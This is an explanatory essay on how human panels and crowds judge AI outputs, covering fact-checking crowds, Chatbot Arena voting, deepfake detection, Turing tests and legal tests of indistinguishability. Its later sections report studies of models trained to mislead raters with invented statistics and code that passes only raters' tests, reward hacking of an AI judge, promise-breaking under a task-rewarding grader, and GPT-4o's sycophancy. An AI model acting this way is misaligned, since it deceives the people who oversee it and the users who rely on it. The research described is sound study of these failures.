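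Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, made the comparison fair by scoring every panel against a single journalist who wasn't on it. They used four journalists and 368 articles, including most of those in the Facebook set. When lay raters simply opened an article and judged how misleading it was, about eight of them matched one journalist, but even 54 could not match two. When each rater first had to search for evidence and paste in a link, between three and four matched one journalist and about 15 matched three.

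Searching helped partly because it gave the raters some of the information a journalist would have used. Searching separately also seems to have kept them from making the same mistakes. Raters who reviewed links others had found agreed with each other more, but large panels of them matched the journalists less well than panels whose members had each searched.

The lay raters were a selected group, since they had passed a quiz on the instructions and another on political knowledge. The journalists' views are also an imperfect measure of the truth. About two liberal raters who searched were enough to match one journalist, compared with between five and six conservatives. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the liberals knew more or shared the journalists' biases.

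*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also found that combined crowd ratings of statements rose with the verdicts of two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact in the US and RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia. But the choice of expert matters. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) compared students and freelance workers with journalists and scientists, and found that the crowds' ratings were noticeably closer to the journalists'. A company that tests its panel only against journalists could overestimate how well the panel handles science.

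Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace expert fact-checking on its platforms with Community Notes, corrections that ordinary users write and rate. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowd corrections reduce confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones do. That supports using crowd corrections only if they are accurate, since persuasive but inaccurate corrections could mislead people.

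### The coders in a 2026 study

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people classify texts from 14 political science studies, for instance by whether a speech used moral rhetoric. In the three studies where comparison with the original researchers' codings was possible, the three coders disagreed with those codings no more than they disagreed with each other. This result could easily be mistaken for more evidence in favour of lay panels.

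But the three coders were the paper's authors, Harvard doctoral students trained in political science. They were therefore not lay people, though they did not specialize in every topic.

The study did include a separate group of 165 crowd workers. For two of the 14 studies, the authors also recruited five specialists and had them classify 20 texts per study. Half were texts on which AI models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least:

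| Agreement between | Texts that AI models agreed on | Texts that divided AI models |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist and another | 93% | 60% |
| The authors and the specialists | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd workers and the specialists | 68% | 66% |

On the clear texts, careful students without specialist knowledge did almost as well as the specialists, and the crowd workers did much worse. Attention and general training may have mattered more than knowledge of the topic. On the contested texts, the crowd workers agreed with the specialists more often than the specialists agreed with each other. The specialists agreed with each other 60% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. With only 20 contested texts, this is weak evidence that the crowd workers had any skill.

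When specialists are this divided, hiring more of them is unlikely to help, and the instructions may be at fault. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of coding rules to define its terms and cover mixed cases, and agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

### How votes become a ranking

The public judges AI models on the largest scale through votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a score *R* and assumes that

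P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the formula puts A about 70 points ahead. If B is also 70 points ahead of C, A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

The formula assumes that all voters' preferences fit on one scale. If programmers prefer A and students prefer B, the ranking depends on how many of each visit the site. The votes also combine different criteria, since one visitor may vote for the correct answer and another for the friendlier one.

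*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared a sample of votes by the site's users with the judgments of graduate students who looked up facts before deciding. The students agreed with the users 72% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. So the votes contain information about quality, but people who check facts carefully sometimes judge differently.

Style also affects how people vote on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' replies. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, added the length and formatting of replies to the statistical model that produces its ranking. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold type. After they adjusted for style, some small chatbots with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and other chatbots,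 including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose.

The adjustment can remove credit that a longer answer deserves, because some longer answers are better for containing more. A statistical model of past votes can't fully separate voters who valued the extra content from those who were merely impressed by it. The unadjusted ranking is the better guide to what visitors choose, while the adjusted one may be a better guide to quality. Neither ranking measures whether the extra content is true.

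Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. It reached second place. The publicly released version later placed around thirtieth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, and users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

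According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who look for problems in new models by using them, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have supported or dispelled their doubts. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

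The episode is weaker evidence than it seems for trusting experts over users. The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and people remember a vague warning better when it turns out to be right. Most of the people who exposed the fault were ordinary users, who shared examples of absurd praise. The same public that liked the replies in private could see what was wrong with them when judging whether the praise was deserved, a judgment that a thumbs-up button doesn't record.

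### Choosing raters by the question

The earlier division of questions into fact, perception and norms suggests how to choose raters. For questions of fact, evaluators should choose people who have answered similar questions correctly, whatever their job title. For questions of perception, they should choose the people whose reactions matter. For questions of norms, they should choose whoever has the authority to apply the standard, and have experts supply any facts those people lack.

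Applied to the cases above, this gives the following choices:

| Question | Raters to choose | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medical answer accurate? | Physicians who don't know its source | Lay raters approved 87% of low-accuracy answers |
| Did the reply make this person feel understood? | The person | The crowd came closer than experts to people's own ratings |
| Which passage would most book buyers prefer? | General readers | Trained writers leaned the other way before fine-tuning |
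| Is this news article misleading? | Journalists, or enough lay raters who search for evidence | About 15 such raters matched three journalists |
| Does this text fit the coding rules? | Careful coders with clear rules | Trained students nearly matched specialists on clear texts |
| Is the chatbot's praise deserved? | People who can assess the work it praises | Users' approval did not reveal the flattery |

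An evaluator has to check how well a panel judges the kind of item in question, because a crowd that does well on news articles may do badly on drug doses. A simpler rule would have experts judge facts and lay people judge everything else. But that rule is based on credentials rather than results, so it would reject a cheap lay panel that works for news articles. It also leaves nobody to judge tasks where even experts can't find the answer.

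The news articles are also an example of one word covering two questions: whether an article's claims are false, and whether it misleads its readers. The first is a matter of fact, but the second depends partly on what readers take the article to mean. A journalist may know that a headline is technically true and not realise how many people misread it. To judge whether an article misleads, the evaluator should ask readers what they believe after reading it, then have the journalist check whether those beliefs are true.

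Under the rule, OpenAI could have relied on users' approval to determine what people like, but somebody would still have had to check whether the model's praise and agreement were justified. Lay people could have done some of that checking, for example by reading a bad business plan together with the model's reply to it. The rule wouldn't have required OpenAI to let its testers overrule its users.

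The kidney patient's diet plan needs separate panels of dietitians and patients. The dietitians should decide whether it is safe, and an unsafe plan should not go to a vote. The patients can then say whether they understand a safe plan and could follow it. If the dietitians still prefer a plan that patients find harder to use, the evaluator should ask them what harm the easier plan would do. Any harm they name belongs in the safety check. If they can't name one, the patients' preference should decide.

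## When raters cannot tell AI outputs from human ones

A dietitian can catch an unsafe diet plan that a patient would accept, but it is harder to find anyone who can reliably tell whether a person or a machine made something. Several of the laws described earlier still depend on whether ordinary people can tell. The percentages of correct answers in the two video studies discussed so far are hard to interpret because they mix how well viewers can tell the videos apart with how suspicious they are.

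### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, measures separately how well viewers can tell generated clips from real ones and how readily they answer "AI". It assumes that every clip gives a viewer some impression of artificiality. The impressions from real clips follow a bell curve, and those from generated clips follow another of the same width, shifted towards "artificial". The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the viewer's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the viewer can only guess. The viewer answers "AI" when the impression of artificiality exceeds some cut-off. Suspicious viewers set a lower cut-off than trusting ones, so they answer "AI" more often. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one answer bias.

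To estimate both, write H for the share of generated clips that viewers call AI and F for the share of real clips that they call AI. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means a lean towards answering "real".

Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of real clips AI-generated, compared with 43% of text-to-video clips. That gives a d′ of 0.18 (−0.18 + 0.36), which is close to guessing. They called 79% of clips animated from a still image AI-generated, for a d′ of about 1.2. The two techniques used different generators, which may explain part of the gap. The paper reports a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but viewers answered "AI-generated" a little less than half the time on average, which suggests a slight bias the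 other way.

Bias matters much less when a viewer sees a real clip and a generated one side by side and has to say which is which. The viewer can simply pick whichever looks more artificial. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up (1 + 1 = 2). The chance of a correct choice is therefore

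P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. If d′ is 1, then 1/√2 is 0.707 and P is 76%. If d′ is 0.2, then 0.2/√2 is 0.141 and P is about 56%. Judging one clip at a time is harder. Even a viewer with no bias, whose cut-off lies halfway between the peaks, is right with probability Φ(d′/2), or 69% and 54% in the same two cases.

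Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, ran both kinds of test with 524 people and faces from five image generators, so their results can be used to check the formula. The predicted figures in the table come from converting the single-face accuracy to d′ and applying the two-choice formula.

| Image generator | One face at a time | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, observed |
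|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | 71% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | 87% | 85% |

The predictions are all within four percentage points. StyleGAN, the oldest generator, produced the hardest faces to spot. One likely reason is that the study took its real faces from a collection of Flickr photographs commonly used to train StyleGAN, so StyleGAN's faces resembled them in style. The newer systems' faces tended to look too polished. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a newer generator is harder to detect, and the difficulty may depend on which real pictures the panel sees.

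The same study shows that bias can shift without any gain in sensitivity. After a short general lesson on spotting fakes, people's accuracy in judging single Stable Diffusion faces fell from 88% to 81% because they called more real photographs fake. Lessons about one generator's typical flaws worked better. People who studied GPT-5's flaws improved from 82% to 94% on single faces.

### Faces, voices, video and music

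In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both faces and voices. Each face appeared for less than three seconds, and participants could play each voice only once. The table compares their results with Xue and colleagues' results for silent video. The last column applies the two-choice formula.

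| Material | Generators | Correct, one at a time | d′ | Expected with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Adobe Firefly | 65% | 0.85 | 73% |
| Voices | ElevenLabs | 54% | 0.20 | 56% |
| Video | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62.5% | 0.66 | 68% |

Participants tended to answer "real" for both faces and voices. Skill with faces explained only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices, so a panel of people who are good at spotting fake portraits may be no use for spotting fake voices on phone calls. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, and with voices it predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

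The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that people took AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes the same experiment in more detail. Listeners judged that a clone and a real recording had the same identity about 80% of the time, but when asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. Someone can think a voice sounds just like their sister's and still suspect that it is AI-generated. Interpreting the 80% also requires knowing how often listeners match two real recordings of the same speaker.

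In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found a success rate of 62% across about 287,000 judgments of still images in an online quiz. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard a human song and an AI song and had to say which was which. They did no better than guessing when the researchers paired songs at random, but they could tell the songs apart when the two were very similar. Similar songs probably make it easier to ignore differences of genre or tempo, which have nothing to do with who made the music.

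In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly labelled generated clips 60.3% of the time on average, but the rate varied substantially between generators. A company that wants to know whether people mistake its system's clips for real footage has to test those clips.

The largest synthesis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, is a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and it found that overall sensitivity was not significantly above chance. *DF26* (2026), a collection of generated speeches subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies as showing that people's accuracy with AI video is near chance. But the literature searches for *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* ended in October 2024, before any of the commercial generators in *DF26* came out, so its result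 is not direct evidence about those systems.

### Why a null result does not prove sameness

Accuracy that is "not significantly above chance" also doesn't establish that people can't tell real from fake. In an earlier version of the meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, average accuracy for audio was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 83%. That range is consistent with listeners only guessing, but also with listeners being right four times in five.

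Small studies make this problem worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people generally can't distinguish AI content reliably better than chance. Of the 30, 17 reported no confidence that people could beat chance. One of the 17 asked six athletes and coaches to identify AI-written training plans. They were right 67% of the time, but with so few raters, the interval Ramos uses runs from about 30% to 90%. Twelve of the 30 studies had 21 or fewer raters, and many of their null results would probably have appeared even if the raters had real skill.

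An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. She might decide that people "can't tell" if they would correctly pick the AI clip from a pair between 45% and 55% of the time. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for their accuracy and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) A small or careless study produces a wide interval, so it fails to show equivalence.

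If raters really are guessing, the evaluator needs about 860 independent judgments for an 80% probability of showing that their accuracy is within five percentage points of chance, or about 215 for a margin of ten points. She needs more if each rater gives several answers.

Statistics can't determine which margin to choose, because the choice is a question of norms. An error rate that would be harmless for background music could be serious for a cloned voice asking a bank for money. If the test is for a court, the court should make the final decision on the margin.

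### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. The interrogator chatted with both the person and the machine at once for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human. Every language model was told that it was in a Turing test and should try to seem human. Some were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were trying.

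The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 was judged human less often than real people in both groups, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Whether people can tell GPT-4.5 from a human therefore depends on how the model is told to behave.

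Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%. They recognised that this relies on a null result and pointed out that interrogators did identify ELIZA. This shows that the test could detect a large difference, but not that it could detect a small one. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its 76 Prolific games, which was not significantly below half. The interval around that figure runs from about 31% to 53%, so interrogators may have been picking the human nearly 70% of the time.

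The evidence for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a null result. Interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, so they clearly couldn't pick out the human. This doesn't mean they couldn't tell the two apart, because they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every answer. Jones and Bergen suggest that the model matched people's idea of a human better than real people did. They don't think this counts against the model, since some people would also seem more human than others.

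The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a test with 15-minute conversations. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time therefore didn't enable them to reliably tell either of the first two from a human. But LLaMa's result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of ten points around 50%, because its 90% interval runs from 49% to 62%, past the upper limit of 60%.

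### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has much less training data than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Judges could ask anything, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had the model write its own instructions for passing as human rather than writing a persona themselves.

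Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Under the researchers' preregistered rule, the model passed because this result was not significantly different from chance.

A sample of 36 is too small to rule out much. If each undecided verdict counts as half right, accuracy was 51%, with an interval from about 35% to 68%. The upper end corresponds to a d′ of about 0.65, nearly the same as that of the American video viewers, who could often tell the difference. If the Finnish judges' true accuracy were 65%, a study of this size would have about a 50% chance of missing it. The pass rule also makes it easier for an AI to pass in a small study. Even ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly identified 77% of the time in the five-minute games, would pass about 70% of tests with only ten games.

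The judges' reasons are more informative than their overall score, which was near 50%. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that an answer came from a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, because the model had been instructed to write informally, while many of the real people wrote more correctly. Judges who relied on their knowledge of how AI systems work did better. The overall score therefore reflects both helpful clues and a misleading one, and judges who learned that colloquial Finnish was misleading might do well in a second test.

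### People who often write with AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people who often used language models for writing and had them label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. A majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been through tools meant to disguise them. The raters had no special training. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but also noticed subtler features of the writing.

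The articles came from 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro), so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Developers can easily change a model's vocabulary, and in the fiction study in the previous section, further training removed most of the clichés by which trained writers recognised AI prose. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test, which included GPT-5, people who often used chatbots were no better than others at identifying the human. That is only indirect evidence, since chatting with a bot differs from writing with one, and messages of at most 300 characters offer fewer clues than an article. The article experiment needs repeating with current models.

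An evaluator must also decide whether people like this are the "ordinary" observers the law has in mind. They are useful for finding out whether any detectable difference exists, but they are a bad guide to what most readers would notice. The vote of five is even less representative, because readers usually read an article alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) makes a related distinction in its study of a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious content together.

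Panels that know they are looking for AI may also notice more than people do in daily life, as the eye-tracking study suggested. Ramos describes a 2026 experiment in which 21 women chatted with a person or an AI. The groups were tiny, but those who knew their partner might be an AI correctly judged which it was 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

Accuracy also varies with age. In the study of face generators, people aged 18 to 24 were more accurate than older groups, while another experiment in Ramos's review found that children aged 6 to 10 did no better than chance with images. A panel of students would therefore be a poor choice for evaluating a children's app. Recruiting people who consider themselves AI-literate would not solve the problem, because Xue and colleagues found that such people, and frequent users of AI tools, tended to be more overconfident about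 spotting generated video.

The rater who best fits most legal tests is a typical member of the audience who sees the material alone and has had no special warning. People like Russell's raters are ordinary observers when the audience is professional editors who use AI every day, but not when it is the visitors to a public website.

### What saturation does to the legal tests

If generators improve until ordinary viewers can only guess whether a person or an AI made something, the laws described earlier would all still apply, but their tests of appearance would be less useful for telling cases apart.

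When raters cannot tell AI images from authentic ones, nearly every competent forgery meets the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*'s requirement that it be "indistinguishable" from an authentic image, so the requirement no longer separates serious cases from minor ones. It still excludes crude forgeries. If a teenager uses a bad app to paste a classmate's face onto a naked body, everyone at school may see that the image is fake, and the classmate may still suffer badly. The definition would exclude that image but cover a flawless one that hardly anyone saw.

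On the strict reading of "indistinguishable", the outcome could also depend on panel size. Suppose viewers' d′ for a forgery is 0.2. A defendant who tests 620 viewers with pairs of images will probably get a statistically significant result and argue that people can distinguish the forgery, while a prosecutor who tests 36 will probably get a null result and argue that they can't. A court could avoid this by setting a margin within which images count as indistinguishable and requiring enough viewers to test it.

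Under the looser reading of the Act, an image qualifies if a reasonable viewer would take it for real. This test could fail if people grow suspicious of all images as fakes become common. If viewers call 60% of authentic images fake, they will also call 60% of perfect forgeries fake, and a defendant could say that most people weren't fooled. As with the lawyer's clip, the court should compare how often viewers call the forgery real with how often they call authentic images real.

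When people cannot tell AI outputs from human ones, a duty to give notice if confusion is likely, such as California's for companion chatbots, applies in nearly every case. These chatbots usually have the kind of persona that made GPT-4.5 convincing. An operator could hardly argue that the conversation itself shows users they are talking to a machine, and would have to rely on the app's name or advertising. Giving everyone notice is then cheaper than studying whether the law requires it.

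The EU's exception for obvious AI covers fewer cases for the same reason, and most of the examples that remain in the European Commission's guidelines are obvious because of their setting. Nobody expects a human to answer through a kitchen appliance, however natural its voice sounds. A panel that only hears the voice can't judge whether the AI is obvious in that setting, so the provider should ask people who are using the appliance in a kitchen.

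### Marking, disclosure and harm

One replacement is to mark AI content when a system creates it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and to offer a way to detect them. The duty applies whether or not the content would fool anyone, so nobody has to judge how a hypothetical observer would see it. It has exceptions for ordinary editing, and under the Commission's guidelines it doesn't cover source code or messages that only machines read.

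Marking works best when developers cooperate. Someone who wants to make an illegal image can look for a tool that adds no mark, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is authentic. Software that looks for flaws could catch some unmarked images. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that AI models now outperform people in their twenties and thirties at this task, though none had done so as recently as June 2026. But Guo and colleagues note that automatic detectors often do worse on generators they haven't met before. Viewers also can't see a machine-readable mark, so the Commission says that publishers of deepfakes must add a visible or audible label too.

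If AI systems disclose what they are by default, nobody has to decide who would be confused. The Commission applies this approach to AI agents, which may contact people the developer didn't anticipate. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal directly with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table should say that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

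The main drawback of these notices is that people stop seeing them when they appear everywhere. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and asks providers to suit the notice to the situation. It also rejects vague wording, such as calling a chatbot an "assistant" or announcing that services on a website use AI. Panels would still be useful for testing notices. An evaluator would show people the product with its notice and later ask who or what had been replying, rather than ask whether they can detect the AI unaided. If many answer "a person", the notice has failed, whatever its wording.

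A third approach is to judge content by the harm it does rather than by how real it looks. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* already has conditions about consent and harm, so removing its indistinguishability requirement would mainly extend it to crude forgeries. The law would then better match the harm, because people can feel humiliated by a picture even if nobody believes it.

The appearance test also protects some speech. Without it, a harsh cartoon of a naked politician might fall under the law, so legislators would need an explicit exception for satire or a narrower definition of harm. Appearance also matters when the harm depends on people believing something false. A cloned voice can't trick a bank clerk who recognises it as a clone, and a fake video of a riot causes panic only if people think the riot happened. For intimate images, though, a panel would mainly judge whether the person depicted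 is recognisable, and it should include people who know that person.

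## When raters cannot judge whether an answer is good

Evaluators need raters to notice which answer is better, but raters who can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one will base their approval on something they can see, such as length, confidence or a neat layout. The lay people who approved most of the low-accuracy medical answers in the study by Shekar and colleagues were in this position. Being unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote an answer is a less serious problem, because raters may still be able to judge its quality. For example, a reader who doesn't know which of them wrote a recipe can still cook the dish and decide whether it tastes good.

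### Two programs that look the same

Suppose an AI writes two programs that sort a list of names. The first works on any list, but the second loses every name after the thousandth. A rater who can't read code tests both programs on the same five names, and both return the same correctly sorted list. If he approves both or rejects both, he is wrong about one of them.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives this limit a mathematical form. Write P(s) for what a rater perceives of an answer s, and g for whatever the rater does to turn that perception into a verdict. The verdict on s is then g(P(s)), and

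if P(s₁) = P(s₂), then g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂))

Two answers that look identical to a rater must therefore get the same verdict. To tell them apart, the rater has to look at something new, such as a longer list. Thinking harder about the same five names doesn't help, because it changes only g. Neither does tossing a coin, which is as likely to favour the faulty program as the working one.

Raters can also fail when they do see a difference between answers. A lay person can see that one answer recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and another recommends 50, and still not know which is right. In Mahran's terms, telling two things apart is necessary for judging them correctly but not sufficient.

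Raters can't report their own blind spots either. If the evaluator asks the rater whether he tested the programs thoroughly, he will give the same answer about both. To discover the problem, she needs another way to tell the programs apart, such as asking a programmer or using a set of test items with known faults.

Recruiting a hundred more raters who each try five names would not help. Mahran proves that adding an observer lets a group distinguish more only if that observer can tell apart two things that all the others confuse. A single rater who tried 1,001 names would be enough to expose the fault. But if the panel then took a majority vote, it would approve the faulty program by 101 votes to 1. The proof concerns what raters could work out by pooling everything they saw, and a vote count discards most of that information. The evaluator should therefore ask raters to record what they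 tested, and investigate any objection that others can reproduce, even if only one rater raised it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that variety among judges matters more than their number. In one part of the study, panels of language models judged claims about science and technology. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models, but did not help panels of copies of one model.

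### Approval and correctness after training

The problem gets worse when developers use raters' approval to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and adjust the original model so that its answers score well. If raters can't see a kind of mistake, training does not discourage it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a theoretical case in which an evaluator chooses between an informed system and an uninformed "quack". The quack can improve its chances of being chosen by giving answers that the evaluator already finds plausible.

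Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks: answering a two-option question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

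One reward model for the passages was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests that people wrote in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
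|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics, and one rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program, but it passed every test the raters wrote, so they didn't see the fault.

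In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about ordinary training. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the Arena-based reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two setups in full.

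Their criticism is convincing for the passages, and it makes the table poor evidence that normal training usually produces a model that fools raters. But the raters had the whole passage, so their mistakes are still good evidence that a model trained to sound plausible can fool careful people who are short of time. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive is real and that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice. User approval can encourage flattery, for example, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

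Newer experiments show that an AI judge's approval can also be a poor guide to correctness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising even after the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and began to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions included remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and the judge's checks had become shorter and more superficial. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 97% of planted flaws with a user's feedback and 77% without it, yet an AI judge preferred the versions written without the feedback.

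A model's behavior may also come to depend on what its grader rewards. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders want honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

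The copy with the task-rewarding grader broke the promise 87% of the time in a version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, and the copy with the honesty-rewarding grader broke it 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These were research versions without safety training, and the grader in the documents was a program rather than a panel. But the result matters for panels because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval will give the same answers as one that optimizes for being right wherever the grader judges well. High approval therefore can't show which kind of model a developer has, and the two will differ on the questions that raters can't judge.

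### When experts reach the limit

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on a huge number of computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. A thirteenth referee using the same methods would probably not have removed the remaining doubt. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that software could verify step by step.

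Theoretical computer scientists now have a related problem with ordinary papers. The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665.

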